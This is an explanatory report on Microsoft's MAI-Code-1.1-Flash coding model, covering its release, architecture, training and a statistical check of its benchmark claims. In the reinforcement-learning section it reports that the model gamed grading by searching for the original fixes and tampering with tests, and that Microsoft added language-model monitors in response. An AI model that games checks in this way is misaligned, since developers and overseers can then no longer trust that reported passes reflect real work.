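# MAI-Code-1.1-Flash: accuracy, speed, image input and price of Microsoft's August 2026 coding model

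## What Microsoft released in August 2026

MAI-Code-1.1-Flash is a small language model for writing and editing software. Microsoft AI (MAI), the division that builds Microsoft's own models, released it on 11 August 2026 in GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant of Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. Developers type a question or request in a code editor, a command line or GitHub's website, and a model answers it or changes the code. Either the developer or GitHub picks the model. GitHub's comparison guide lists about thirty, most of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

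MAI-Code-1.1-Flash replaced MAI-Code-1-Flash, which was then ten weeks old. Microsoft AI claims in *MAI Code 1.1 Flash* (2026) that the new model writes better code, streams its answers 25% faster, needs 25% fewer tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) to finish a task, and costs a quarter as much. GitHub added in its release notice that the model accepts images, and put the price cut at 73%.

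GitHub has announced, in a blog feed headed *Secret scanning on demand for developers and agents*, that it will retire MAI-Code-1.1-Flash from Copilot on 18 December 2026. It introduced the successors, MAI Code 2 and MAI Code 2 Flash, on 17 November 2026. Microsoft also offers a version of MAI-Code-1.1-Flash to download and run locally.

### The June model and Microsoft's motive

Microsoft launched MAI-Code-1-Flash on 2 June 2026 at Build, its annual developer conference, as one of seven in-house models for reasoning, code, images, voice and transcription. It was the first Microsoft coding model in Copilot, according to The AI Economy's *Microsoft's MAI Slate Just Became a Real Portfolio*. Copilot had run mainly on OpenAI's models since it started in 2021, and later added Anthropic's Claude and others.

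Microsoft first released MAI-Code-1-Flash to about 10% of individual users, according to the keynote footnotes in Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026). They could use it in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. On 2 June 2026, GitHub described it as the "first in a new wave of purpose-built coding models from Microsoft". It handled only text. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) stresses that Microsoft trained it without distillation from other companies' models, meaning that it was not trained on their output. In *Building a hill-climbing machine* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it "comparable to Haiku but cheaper", referring to Anthropic's line of small models.

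Business and enterprise customers got access later that month (GitHub, *MAI-Code-1-Flash for Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise*, 2026). According to Microsoft AI's *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026), "millions of developers" had used the model by 23 July. On the day the new version came out, GitHub announced that the old one would remain available until 10 September (*Upcoming deprecation of MAI-Code-1-Flash*, 2026).

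Copilot already had good models, but Microsoft built its own mostly to save money. In June, Suleyman said that Microsoft pays Anthropic a lot and wants to "reduce and ultimately eliminate that cost", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft replaces OpenAI, Anthropic with own AI in some apps* (2026). Microsoft gets OpenAI's models at a discount for now because of their long partnership. That arrangement will end, and Bloomberg reported that Suleyman's team is trying to make sure Microsoft does not then have to pay whatever the leading labs charge.

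Microsoft's other worry is its dependence on outside AI companies. It has put $13 billion into OpenAI and last year announced an investment of up to $5 billion in Anthropic, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft unveils seven homegrown AI models in bid for long-term self-sufficiency*. But Google and Amazon, both rivals of Microsoft, also back Anthropic, and OpenAI has moved closer to Amazon. In *Optimizing the frontier performance curve* (2026), Suleyman argued more generally that a business has to assume any one model could disappear, through a security incident, a policy dispute or a geopolitical shift, and so should be able to swap each model for another. A renegotiation with OpenAI in 2025 freed Microsoft to build competing models, as Stan (2026) noted in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*.

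Microsoft did not need to match the world's best models for any of this, and at Build it did not try to. Axios' *Microsoft debuts Scout agent, homegrown reasoning model* (2026) described even the largest of the new language models, MAI-Thinking-1, as midsized and meant to compete more on cost than on raw ability. In July, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made this a strategy. ITPro's *We are now seeing MAI models outperform general-purpose frontier models* quotes him as writing of "using the right model for each task", with cheaper in-house models doing work that does not need an expensive one.

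Customers also had reason to want a cheaper model. The day before Build, GitHub replaced Copilot's flat-rate subscriptions with usage-based charges, and some developers shared projections that their heavier work would cost 10 to 50 times as much. The AI Economy called a model that uses fewer tokens the most direct technical answer Microsoft could give to a problem its own pricing had just made acute. That seems right, though it is an inference from the timing.

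The shift to MAI models was still small in the summer of 2026. Bloomberg's unnamed source said tens of thousands of prompts a week went to MAI models in Excel and Outlook, a minor share of Microsoft's AI use. Stan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic still handled most of the traffic in Copilot.

### How a model works inside Copilot

A token is roughly a short word or part of one. Code uses many tokens because brackets, indentation and long variable names all count. A model produces its answer one token at a time and providers charge by the token, so using more tokens increases both the wait and the cost.

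Microsoft uses the word "agentic" in nearly everything it has written about these models. In agentic coding, the model works through many steps, and it may take dozens before it reports back. Suppose a developer asks Copilot to fix a calendar program's test that fails every 29 February. The model reads the test, searches for the function that computes the date, edits that function, runs the test again, finds a different error and edits once more. A model that answers only once would have to guess the cause from whatever text the developer pasted in.

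The model only produces text, so it cannot do any of this alone. It can write a request to open a file or run a command, but other software, called the harness, has to carry out the request and return the result. Visual Studio Code's *MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) describes the harness in Microsoft's editor as connecting the model, the tools and the editor. The harness also supplies the standing instructions and determines which tools are available, so the same model can do well in one harness and badly in another. This matters for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash because Microsoft both trained and measured it in Copilot's harness.

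Each file the model opens and each line of test output adds to the text it must process at the next step. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. For MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, that is about 256,000 tokens (256K). If a line of code takes ten tokens, the window holds about 25,000 lines, but the instructions, the conversation so far and the model's own reasoning must also fit. A large company's code will not fit, which is one reason so much of the work is searching for the right file.

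MAI-Code-1.1-Flash is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its parameters for each token. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and an ordinary "dense" model uses all of them for every token. In a mixture of experts, some layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token. Such a model therefore has two sizes. The total parameter count determines how much memory it needs, because any expert may be needed for the next token. The active parameter count, which is the number used for any one token, largely determines how much computation it takes to run.

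Microsoft AI's *MAI-Code-1.1-Flash model card* (2026) lists 138 billion parameters in total and 5 billion active, so the model uses under 4% of its parameters for each token. As a rule of thumb, processing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter, or about 10 billion operations for this model and 276 billion for a dense model of the same total size. MAI-Thinking-1 has nearly the same proportions, with 1 trillion parameters in total and 35 billion active, according to *Microsoft strikes out on its own*. The "5-billion-parameter" figure that Microsoft and the press use for the coding model is the active count. Running the model locally requires enough memory for all 138 billion parameters.

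### Specification and intended use

MAI-Code-1.1-Flash accepts text and images as input and outputs only text, according to its model card, the data sheet Microsoft published with the model. It can therefore write the code for a web page from a screenshot, but it cannot generate images. Microsoft trained it between March and August 2026, starting from a compressed version of MAI-Thinking-1.

The data for pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text and code, end in December 2025. The model is therefore probably unfamiliar with programming libraries that came out or changed their commands in spring 2026, unless the harness or the developer puts the documentation into the context window. The card lists English as the only supported language, which presumably refers to requests and explanations, since the card doesn't list programming languages. According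 to a footnote in GitHub's comparison guide, Microsoft keeps improving its MAI models and their behaviour may change with new versions of the weights, so a test from August may not describe exactly what a user got in November.

A model like this is useful for small requests, which make up most of what a programmer asks for. Examples include renaming a function, writing a missing test, fixing a bug with a clear error message, and finding the login code in a repository (a project's collection of files and their history). Developers make such requests many times a day, and if they wait for each answer, they will notice the speed more than any extra depth of reasoning. GitHub recommends fast, light models for quick edits, utility functions, syntax questions and simple prototypes. It recommends larger models for complex refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does), decisions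 about architecture, and bugs that span several files.

Microsoft's own documents are a little unclear about where MAI-Code-1.1-Flash falls on that scale. In its release notice, GitHub called it a "small-tier" model for lightweight work. The comparison guide lists it under general-purpose coding and writing, a step up from the category that holds Claude Haiku 4.5. The model card also lists refactoring and agentic coding in real repositories among the model's uses. These descriptions can all be true, since a small model can take on a long task but fail at it more often than a large one. In the card, Microsoft compares the model with Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which shows the class it had in mind.

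A small model can share work with a larger one. Suleyman gave an example from computer security, where Microsoft designed a small MAI model to take up to 90% of the tasks in a system called MDASH and leave the hardest 10% to GPT-5.4. Copilot can divide work in a similar way when GitHub picks the model for each request. Suleyman also wrote that Microsoft's own models cut graphics processor costs by 50% to 90% in many cases. This is Microsoft's own figure, and it covers image and voice models as well as code.

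### The claims

Microsoft AI made nearly all the claims, and GitHub, which Microsoft owns, made the rest. In the table, Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a public set of command-line tasks for models, .NET is Microsoft's platform for building applications, and code survival is the share of AI-written code still present after a set period of editing.

| Claim, compared with MAI-Code-1-Flash | Who made it | Supporting data published? |
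|---|---|---|
| Better code: 22% improvement on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Microsoft AI | Yes, the model card has the scores of both models |
| Better code: 15% improvement on .NET tasks | Microsoft AI | No, only the percentage |
| Code survival up 4%, return visits by users up 9% | Microsoft AI | No, only the percentages |
| Answers stream 25% faster | Microsoft AI | No, only the percentage |
| 25% fewer tokens per task | Microsoft AI | In part: averages for two benchmarks, none for everyday use in Copilot |
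| Accepts images | GitHub and Microsoft AI | Yes, scores on web-development tests, some of them internal to Microsoft |
| A quarter of the price, or 73% off the list price | Microsoft AI and GitHub respectively | Yes, in GitHub's public price list |

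## How the model was trained for GitHub Copilot

Microsoft started from a compressed copy of a larger model, tuned it lightly on examples, gave it about 2 million practice tasks and then had it work through coding problems that software graded. The model card describes this in a few sentences. Microsoft AI's technical report on the larger model, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), is far more detailed. The coding model probably shares many of the larger model's methods, but the card doesn't specify which.

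### The base model

In pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text, and each error leads to a slight adjustment of its weights. Microsoft pretrained the base of MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens, using 8,192 processors. Code made up 55% of the text, science and mathematics another 21%, and most of the rest was web pages, books and PDFs. In the next phase, called mid-training, Microsoft trained the model on 3.55 trillion more tokens from a better-quality selection of the same material. This phase also extended the context window from about 16,000 tokens to 256,000.

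Microsoft AI says the training data includes web pages up to September 2025, PDFs up to December 2025 and public GitHub code up to June 2025. The December 2025 cut-off in the coding model's card may therefore be six months too late for code. However, the model may have been trained on newer code, since Microsoft collected some of the training data as late as July 2026, according to Microsoft AI's *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash* (2026).

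Microsoft built the coding model from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) taken after mid-training, which it compressed to 5 billion active parameters. The coding model therefore began with the base model's broad knowledge, but without the later training that taught MAI-Thinking-1 to reason at length.

The card gives no method for the compression, but an entry in the data summary for "Mid-training RKLD synthetic data" is a clue. RKLD usually stands for reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one model's predictions are from another's. Developers use it to train a small model to imitate a large one. If Microsoft did that here, it distilled the coding model from its own larger model.

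### Examples and practice tasks

Microsoft then used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with good responses so that it learns to produce similar ones. This step was light and served mainly to make the model follow instructions and formats reliably. Formats matter a lot in agentic coding because the harness can carry out the model's requests only if they are in the expected form. For example, a request to open a file without naming it wastes a step.

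In the next phase, which Microsoft calls "mid2", the model trained on about 2 million AI-generated agentic tasks, in two stages from simpler to more complex. Starting with simpler tasks helps because a model learns little if it fails every task. Microsoft has published no examples, but an early task might ask for a change to one function, and a later one for a change that affects several files. Microsoft AI explains in the data summary that good human-made examples are scarce and that it needed many tasks with answers that software could check.

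The card also lists "process supervision" among the techniques, which normally means judging the intermediate steps as well as the final result. The card doesn't describe how the model learned from the mid2 tasks. The name "mid2" suggests continued next-token training, this time on records of tasks a model had worked through.

### One reinforcement-learning episode

Up to this point, the model mostly learned by imitation. In reinforcement learning, it tries a task, gets a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. This can teach it things that weren't in the examples, such as how to recover from its own mistakes. Each task comes in an environment. For coding, the environment is a repository with a problem to solve and tests to check the solution.

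In this invented example of the procedure Microsoft AI used for MAI-Thinking-1, a billing program crashes when it renews a yearly subscription that began on 29 February, and a user has reported that the subscription should renew on 28 February. Microsoft's software creates a container, an isolated computer system, holding the program as it was before its developers fixed the bug. The model gets the problem description, a tool for running commands and a tool for replacing text in files, but not the test that will decide its score.

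The model searches the code for "renew" and finds a function that adds one to the year. It runs the function on 29 February 2028 and gets an error, because 2029 has no 29 February. It edits the function to use 28 February instead and runs the existing tests, which pass. Then it writes a closing message without a tool request, which ends the episode.

The grading software then adds the hidden tests and runs them. The model's edit must pass the tests that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, as well as those that passed both before and after. In this example it passes them all, so it earns a reward of 1. An attempt that renewed the subscription on 1 March would earn 0, regardless of the quality of its code.

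The model tries the same problem many times, and the update depends on how each attempt compares with the others. Microsoft first ran 16 attempts and dropped the problem if fewer than 5% or more than 80% of them succeeded. Otherwise it ran a full set of 128. The score for each attempt, called its advantage, is:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

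If 32 of the 128 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely, with limits on how much any one update can change the model. Every token in an attempt gets the same credit, so a pointless search in a successful attempt counts as much as the edit that fixed the bug. Over many attempts, pointless searches should appear about as often in failures as in successes, so their effects should roughly cancel out.

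A model can pass the tests without solving the problem. Microsoft AI caught its model searching the internet and the repository's history for the original fix, and tampering with the tests. The company restricted internet access, deleted the repository's later history and restored the test files before grading. The model could still cheat in other ways, such as altering the testing software, so Microsoft also used language models to monitor the attempts. Developers who use any model trained this way should check whether it has changed their tests as well as their code.

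### How many environments?

The model card gives "more than 150,000 environments" for this last step, while Microsoft AI's announcement gives "hundreds of thousands". A total of 250,000 would fit both, but the card's figure may be out of date. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Code-1-Flash model card* (2026), published in June, has the same 150,000 environments and the same 2 million mid2 tasks, in almost the same words. The August card also still describes support for Copilot's command-line tool as planned, although elsewhere it lists the model as available in every version of Copilot. Microsoft seems to have reused the June text and updated only parts of it.

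According to the technical report, Microsoft AI built such a collection for MAI-Thinking-1, starting with 102 million pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from public GitHub repositories. About 4.87 million met its first conditions, such as including tests and a link to a reported issue. An AI agent built a working container for 2.08 million of these. Further checks left 265,617 environments from 94,044 repositories. That number of environments would fit both of Microsoft's figures for the coding model, but Microsoft hasn't said that it used the same collection.

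The two cards give the same numbers, so they don't show why the August model is better than the June one. The August card lists MAI-Code-1-Flash as a dependency of the new model but describes training that starts from MAI-Thinking-1, so it is unclear how much of the June model went into its successor.

### Training inside Copilot's harness

MAI-Thinking-1 practised with two simple tools. For the coding model, Microsoft used the same harness that runs Copilot for customers, so the model practised with the tools and instructions it would have in real use. This should help in small ways. The model learns which search tool finds a function fastest, how much of a long error message the harness returns, and how to write an edit that works the first time, and a mistake in any of these adds a step.

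Microsoft AI argues in the card that improvements measured in this harness therefore "translate into real-world developer quality". That is plausible for Copilot, but Microsoft's documents include no experiment that isolates the effect of training in this harness. Such an experiment would require training the same model in a different harness and comparing the two versions in Copilot.

The same argument is a reason for caution about using the model outside Copilot. Another coding tool may name its tools differently, expect edits in another format or give conflicting instructions. Learned behavior that saved steps in Copilot could then add steps, and a score from Copilot's harness would overstate how well the model performs in the other tool.

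Some of a model's skill carries over to settings it was not trained for. MAI-Thinking-1 had no training environments designed for terminal work, yet it solved 46% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Microsoft also turned the June coding model into a model for Excel by training it further in an Excel environment. Microsoft AI reports that, judging by user feedback, the Excel model is on par with GPT-5.6 for the most common tasks. MAI-Code-1.1-Flash gets no such extra training when a developer connects it to a tool other than Copilot, so the developer should try it on a few familiar tasks before trusting the published scores.

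### Keeping easy answers short

Models that learn to reason before answering tend to do it even when the question is trivial. Microsoft says it trained MAI-Code-1.1-Flash to keep simple answers short and to spend more tokens on hard problems, which it calls adaptive solution length. The card doesn't explain how, but Microsoft AI describes a method for MAI-Thinking-1 that has this effect. During most of the reinforcement learning, it subtracted a penalty from the reward:

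penalty = 0.25 × share of attempts that succeed × (length of the answer ÷ maximum length)

For an answer that uses a quarter of the maximum length, the penalty is 0.05 if 80% of attempts at the problem succeed and about 0.006 if only 10% do. Because the penalty is eight times as large on the easy problem, the model learns to reserve longer reasoning for problems where it might help.

During training, the software can measure how hard a problem is by counting how often the model solves it. In Copilot, the model can estimate difficulty only from the request and the files it has opened. A request that looks easy but turns out to be hard, such as a one-line change to code that many other files depend on, could therefore get too little reasoning. Developers who know about the difficulty can help by mentioning it in the request.

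### The "hill climbing machine" and user data

Hill climbing is an old name for improving something by making a change, measuring the result, and keeping the change if the result is better. Microsoft uses "hill climbing machine" for everything it needs to improve models this way, including the data, training environments, rewards, tests and computing infrastructure. In the August announcement, Microsoft AI summed up the cycle as "ship, learn, improve, repeat". After the June release, developers told Microsoft that command-line tasks and .NET mattered to them, so it concentrated on those for the new version.

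Microsoft also uses data from Copilot use to improve the model. In a July post about the June model, the Visual Studio Code team said that the model would improve through "aggregated usage signals from consumer plans", and that Microsoft does not train on data from Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise customers. The August data summary shows that Microsoft uses more than statistics such as how often people accept a suggestion, which is what "aggregated usage signals" suggests.

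Microsoft AI says it trained the model on prompts and their context from Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ users who had not opted out. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote new answers to these prompts. Microsoft also used the prompts to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. A reward model is useful for judging qualities that no test can check, such as whether an explanation is clear.

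Microsoft says it first removed identifying information, images, records of tool use and safety-sensitive content. It also says it did not use Copilot's answers to those users as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Even so, the context around a coding prompt may well include the user's code. People on the three consumer plans who don't want Microsoft to train on their code need to opt out.

### What else went into the training data

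The data summary is a standard disclosure form, and many of its answers are broad. It lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text and fewer than 1 million images, including screenshots of user interfaces. The named public sources are GitHub repositories, Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Microsoft also bought data under contracts that keep the sellers confidential, and collected web pages with its Bing crawler between February 2024 and December 2025. It acknowledges that the data includes copyrighted material and says it left out sites that had opted out of training.

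Microsoft's statement that it did not distil from other companies' models can be true in the usual sense even if those models helped to choose and describe the training data. Microsoft AI's *Data Summary for MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026), which covers the June model, lists OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 among the models that helped to prepare the data by labelling it, judging its quality and writing descriptions of public code. For the August model, Microsoft AI says that internal versions of MAI-Thinking-1 produced the synthetic text for "direct training", and that no publicly available general-purpose model did. The August form no longer mentions GPT-4o or GPT-5, but its wording would still allow them to help prepare the data.

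Microsoft also discloses that the later training included variants of SWE-Bench, a benchmark built from real GitHub bug reports. The data summary lists a synthetic set called "SWE Bench (Train/Hard)". "Train" presumably refers to tasks meant for training, separate from those in the test, and Microsoft AI says it removed overlaps with the benchmarks it uses for evaluation. The model was probably not trained on the test's answers, but it was trained on the same type of problem, so its SWE-Bench score may be higher than its success rate on less familiar kinds of work.

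## Checking the accuracy claims against the benchmarks

Microsoft's claim that MAI-Code-1.1-Flash writes better code than its predecessor rests mainly on two public benchmarks. The new model's scores are equivalent to solving 5 more of the 500 tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, which come from real software projects, and 10 more of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The first gain is too small to show an improvement. The second is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

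### What the benchmarks ask a model to do

SWE-Bench Verified takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). As in the invented subscription example, the model gets a problem description and the old code, and its change must pass every hidden test.

In one of the problems, Django, a framework for building websites, accepted usernames that ended in a line break. The developers fixed this by changing the end-of-text symbol in two search patterns. Many of the other fixes are longer, but they all come from the same few projects and the same programming language.

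The word "Verified" means that people checked the problems. OpenAI hired software engineers to review 1,699 problems from the original SWE-Bench, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 whose descriptions and tests seemed fair.

Terminal-Bench gives the model a command line and a task to finish. *Terminal-Bench* (2026), the paper on version 2.0, describes 89 tasks, each with its own computing environment, a human-written solution, and tests. The tasks include system administration, data processing and security as well as programming. In an example from Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), the model must train a program to classify Yelp reviews. The program must be smaller than 150 megabytes and reach an accuracy of at least 0.62 on reviews hidden from the model. Here too all the tests must pass, so a program with an accuracy of 0.61 earns nothing.

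Terminal-Bench 2.1 came out in May 2026, after the maintainers found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Nine depended on outside software or data that had since changed, and eight gave some valid solutions too little time, memory or processing power. In the remaining faulty tasks, the instructions didn't match the tests. For example, one task's instructions specified a PostgreSQL query, but its tests were written for Spark SQL. Scores on versions 2.0 and 2.1 are therefore not directly comparable.

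### The published scores

The pass rates below come from Microsoft AI's model card for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. The task counts follow from the pass rates.

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified | Tasks out of 500 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tasks out of 89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 72.6% | 363 | 62.9% | 56 |
| MAI-Code-1-Flash | 71.6% | 358 | 51.7% | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.8% | 349 | 49.4% | 44 |
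| GPT-5.4 mini | 69.2% | 346 | 60.7% | 54 |

The advertised "22% improvement" on Terminal-Bench is a relative gain, from 51.7 to 62.9. That is 11.2 percentage points, so the new model solves about 11 more tasks in every 100, not 22. Microsoft's announcement leaves out the gain on SWE-Bench Verified, which is 1 percentage point, or 1.4% in relative terms.

Microsoft gives two different accounts of where it ran the Terminal-Bench test. In the announcement, Microsoft AI says it measured the 22% gain in Copilot CLI, Copilot's command-line tool. In the card, it says it ran both benchmarks in a harness based on Visual Studio Code. Both accounts probably refer to the same runs, because the card's scores work out to exactly the advertised 22% gain. The error may well be in the card, since its remarks on Copilot CLI were already out of date on release day, when GitHub listed the tool as supported.

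The harness can affect a benchmark score more than the model does. GPT-5.4 mini has at least four published scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, including two from Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. Codex CLI is OpenAI's command-line coding tool, and Terminus 2 is a harness that the Terminal-Bench team maintains.

| Harness for GPT-5.4 mini | Published by | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | Snorkel AI | 66.1% |
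| Copilot's harness | Microsoft AI | 60.7% |
| Terminus 2 | Vals AI | 54.7% |
| Terminus 2 | Snorkel AI | 36.9% |

Much of this spread may come from time limits. Buchanan, Linderman and Re found in *Benchmarks as Software* that moving the same OpenAI model from Codex to Terminus 2 lowered its score by up to 29.9 percentage points. The gap closed when they gave the model a larger budget for each task, so it had been running out of time on tasks it could solve. Different time limits or reasoning settings might also explain why two organisations got such different scores from the same model in Terminus 2.

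A score from Copilot's harness is the right one for Copilot users, but it doesn't show that MAI-Code-1.1-Flash is the better model overall, since GPT-5.4 mini scored 66.1% in Codex CLI, higher than Microsoft's 62.9%.

### How much of the gain could be luck

A model's output is partly random, so a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Averaging several runs reduces the effect of chance on the score, but the model card doesn't give the number of runs or any margin of error.

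Microsoft appears to have run Terminal-Bench once per model, because all four scores correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 89. If each score were an average of five runs, any one of them would match a whole number only about one time in five, and all four would match about one time in 600. The SWE-Bench scores also match whole numbers of tasks, but this is weaker evidence because an average of several runs would match about half the time.

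The standard error measures how far a score is likely to be from the model's true rate of success. For a single run, the usual formula is:

standard error = √(pass rate × (1 − pass rate) ÷ number of tasks)

For MAI-Code-1.1-Flash on Terminal-Bench, the standard error is √(0.629 × 0.371 ÷ 89), or 5.1 percentage points. For MAI-Code-1-Flash it is 5.3. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(5.1² + 5.3²), or about 7.4 points, so the gain of 11.2 points is about 1.5 standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much, in either direction, about one time in eight. The 95% confidence interval for the true gain runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 26.

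The new model scored 1.0 point higher on SWE-Bench Verified, but the standard error of the difference is about 2.8 points. Chance would often produce a gap that size, so the benchmark provides no real evidence that the new model is better at fixing bugs in Python projects. It also doesn't rule out an improvement of a few points.

This method probably overstates the uncertainty, because both models attempted the same tasks. Only the tasks that one model solved and the other failed help to tell them apart, so a list of each model's result on every task would help a lot.

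Microsoft has published only total scores, which show a net gain of 10 Terminal-Bench tasks over the previous model but not how many tasks were gained and lost. If the two models were equally good, each task that only one of them solved would be like a coin toss. A split of 10 gained and none lost would then be strong evidence of improvement, because all 10 would go the same way only about one time in 500. A split of 25 gained and 15 lost would be much weaker evidence, because one at least that uneven would happen by chance about 15% of the time. On SWE-Bench Verified, even the best case of 5 tasks gained and none lost would happen by chance one time in 16.

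Repeated runs would help too. The official Terminal-Bench leaderboard's submission instructions specify five attempts at each task, and its scores have margins of about 2 to 3 percentage points. If both models' scores had margins that small, an 11-point gap would probably not be due to luck. More runs would still not show whether the gain extends to command-line work unlike these 89 tasks.

The predecessor's score of 51.7% may also have been unusually low. In June, Microsoft AI reported a score of 54.8% for MAI-Code-1-Flash on a benchmark listed in its model card as "Terminal Bench 2", presumably version 2.0. Version 2.1 had fewer broken tasks, and of the 14 combinations of model and harness that Snorkel AI lists, 12 scored higher on it. The average change was a rise of almost 5 points. MAI-Code-1-Flash's score instead fell by 3 points, and the model used a third fewer tokens per task than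 in June.

The old model may have had a bad run, or Microsoft may have changed the harness or its settings between the two tests. The June score doesn't match a whole number of tasks out of 89, so Microsoft may have averaged several runs or left some tasks out. If the old model typically solves 50 tasks, the new model's gain would shrink from 11.2 percentage points to 6.7.

Still, some gain on Terminal-Bench is more likely than none. Command-line work, which Terminal-Bench tests, was one of Microsoft's targets for this version, and the score rose there while hardly changing on the other benchmark. A buyer can expect the new model to be better at the command line, though not necessarily by 22%.

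### The comparison with other models

On Terminal-Bench, the new model solved two more tasks than GPT-5.4 mini, a difference well within the range of chance. It solved 12 more than Claude Haiku 4.5, a lead of about 1.8 standard errors by the same method. On SWE-Bench Verified, it leads Haiku by 14 tasks and GPT-5.4 mini by 17, both around one standard error. No single lead is convincing alone, but the model is ahead in all four comparisons, so it is probably at least as good as these two in Copilot.

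Haiku's score on SWE-Bench Verified also rose between Microsoft's two cards, from 66.6% in June to 69.8% in August. This 3.2-point rise is more than three times the gain Microsoft measured between its own two models. Haiku also used 23% fewer tokens per task in August, which suggests that Microsoft changed something about the test.

MAI-Code-1-Flash, however, has identical pass rates and token counts in both cards. Microsoft probably retested Haiku but copied the old result for MAI-Code-1-Flash. If so, the card's statement that all the models ran in the same harness with the same settings may not be quite right. Whatever helped Haiku might also have helped MAI-Code-1-Flash, and a rise of just over one point would have put the old model ahead of the new one.

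The same comparison changed even more on Terminal-Bench, where MAI-Code-1-Flash's lead over Haiku fell from 13.2 percentage points in June to 2.3 in August. The repairs to the benchmark may explain part of this, since scores rose by up to 12 points for some of the 19 agents (pairings of a model with a harness) that Buchanan and colleagues tested. The ranking of those agents hardly changed, though. A 13-point lead that nearly disappears within ten weeks is a good reason not to rely on small leads in the August card.

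Microsoft also chose older, relatively weak models for the comparison. Two weeks before the release, the Visual Studio Code team had used live usage data to compare MAI-Code-1-Flash with two newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi K2.7 Code. Developers kept more of those two models' code. The team described both as larger models, which may be why Microsoft left them out of the August card. Vals AI gives GPT-5.6 Luna 79.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Kimi K2.7 Code 67.0%, both using the Terminus 2 harness. Those scores aren't strictly comparable with Microsoft's, but Luna's is so much higher that a different harness is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

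The August card has no result for SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type that Microsoft emphasised in June. Microsoft AI reported then that MAI-Code-1-Flash solved 51.2% of it and Haiku 35.2%, the clearest result in the June card. If Microsoft used the public set of 731 tasks, that 16-point lead is about six standard errors, far too large to be due to chance. The August card also omits SWE-Bench Multilingual, where the June model led by 65.5% to 62.7%, and refers readers to the June card for more general benchmarks.

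Microsoft may have had a good reason to drop SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI had recommended it in February 2026 as a replacement for SWE-Bench Verified, but withdrew that advice after an audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which describes the audit, estimates that about 30% of the tasks were broken, many because their tests rejected correct solutions. However, OpenAI had made similar criticisms of SWE-Bench Verified, which Microsoft kept.

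### The .NET claim

Microsoft says the new model is 15% better on .NET tasks, but it hasn't named the test or given the number of tasks or either model's score. If the figure is a relative gain like the 22%, it could mean a rise in score from 20% to 23% or from 60% to 69%.

The two public benchmarks can't confirm the .NET figure, because SWE-Bench Verified contains only Python projects and Terminal-Bench covers a wide mix of command-line jobs. Microsoft also has internal benchmarks based on real use of Copilot, and the figure may come from one of them. That could make it more relevant to .NET developers than any public score, but nobody outside the company can check it.

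### Why SWE-Bench Verified is a weak test in 2026

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-Bench Verified scores before Microsoft published its August card. It had audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of them had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

Some tests require details that the description never mentions. One requires a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. Other tests check for features that the model wasn't asked to add. About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed, so a model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%.

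The other problem is contamination, where a model has seen the test problems or their solutions during training. The benchmark's problems and fixes are all public, and so are many discussions of them. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and found that each could reproduce details of some problems or their fixes from memory. Gemini gave the description of the Django username problem and the corrected search patterns when given only the problem's identification number.

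Other researchers have tried to measure how common this is. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) reports a 2025 finding by Liang and colleagues that models could name the right file from memory up to 76% of the time for the benchmark's problems, but at most 53% of the time for problems from outside it. Some of those correct answers could be guesses, because well-organised projects have predictable file names, but guessing doesn't easily explain the difference between the two figures.

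*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (September 2026) has stronger evidence. The researchers gave each model a problem's identification number and a few pieces of its description, without access to the code. Every model showed clear signs of prior knowledge on more than 65% of the problems and could recall parts of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18%.

Nobody appears to have published a test like this for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. Microsoft AI doesn't explain how it removed benchmark overlaps from the training data, and removing the problems might not be enough. Django has included the corrected search patterns for years, so a model trained on a recent copy of its code could learn the fix without seeing the benchmark. Anthropic's main scores exclude problems that show signs of memorisation, according to *SWE Atlas* (2026), but Microsoft's card doesn't mention such a step.

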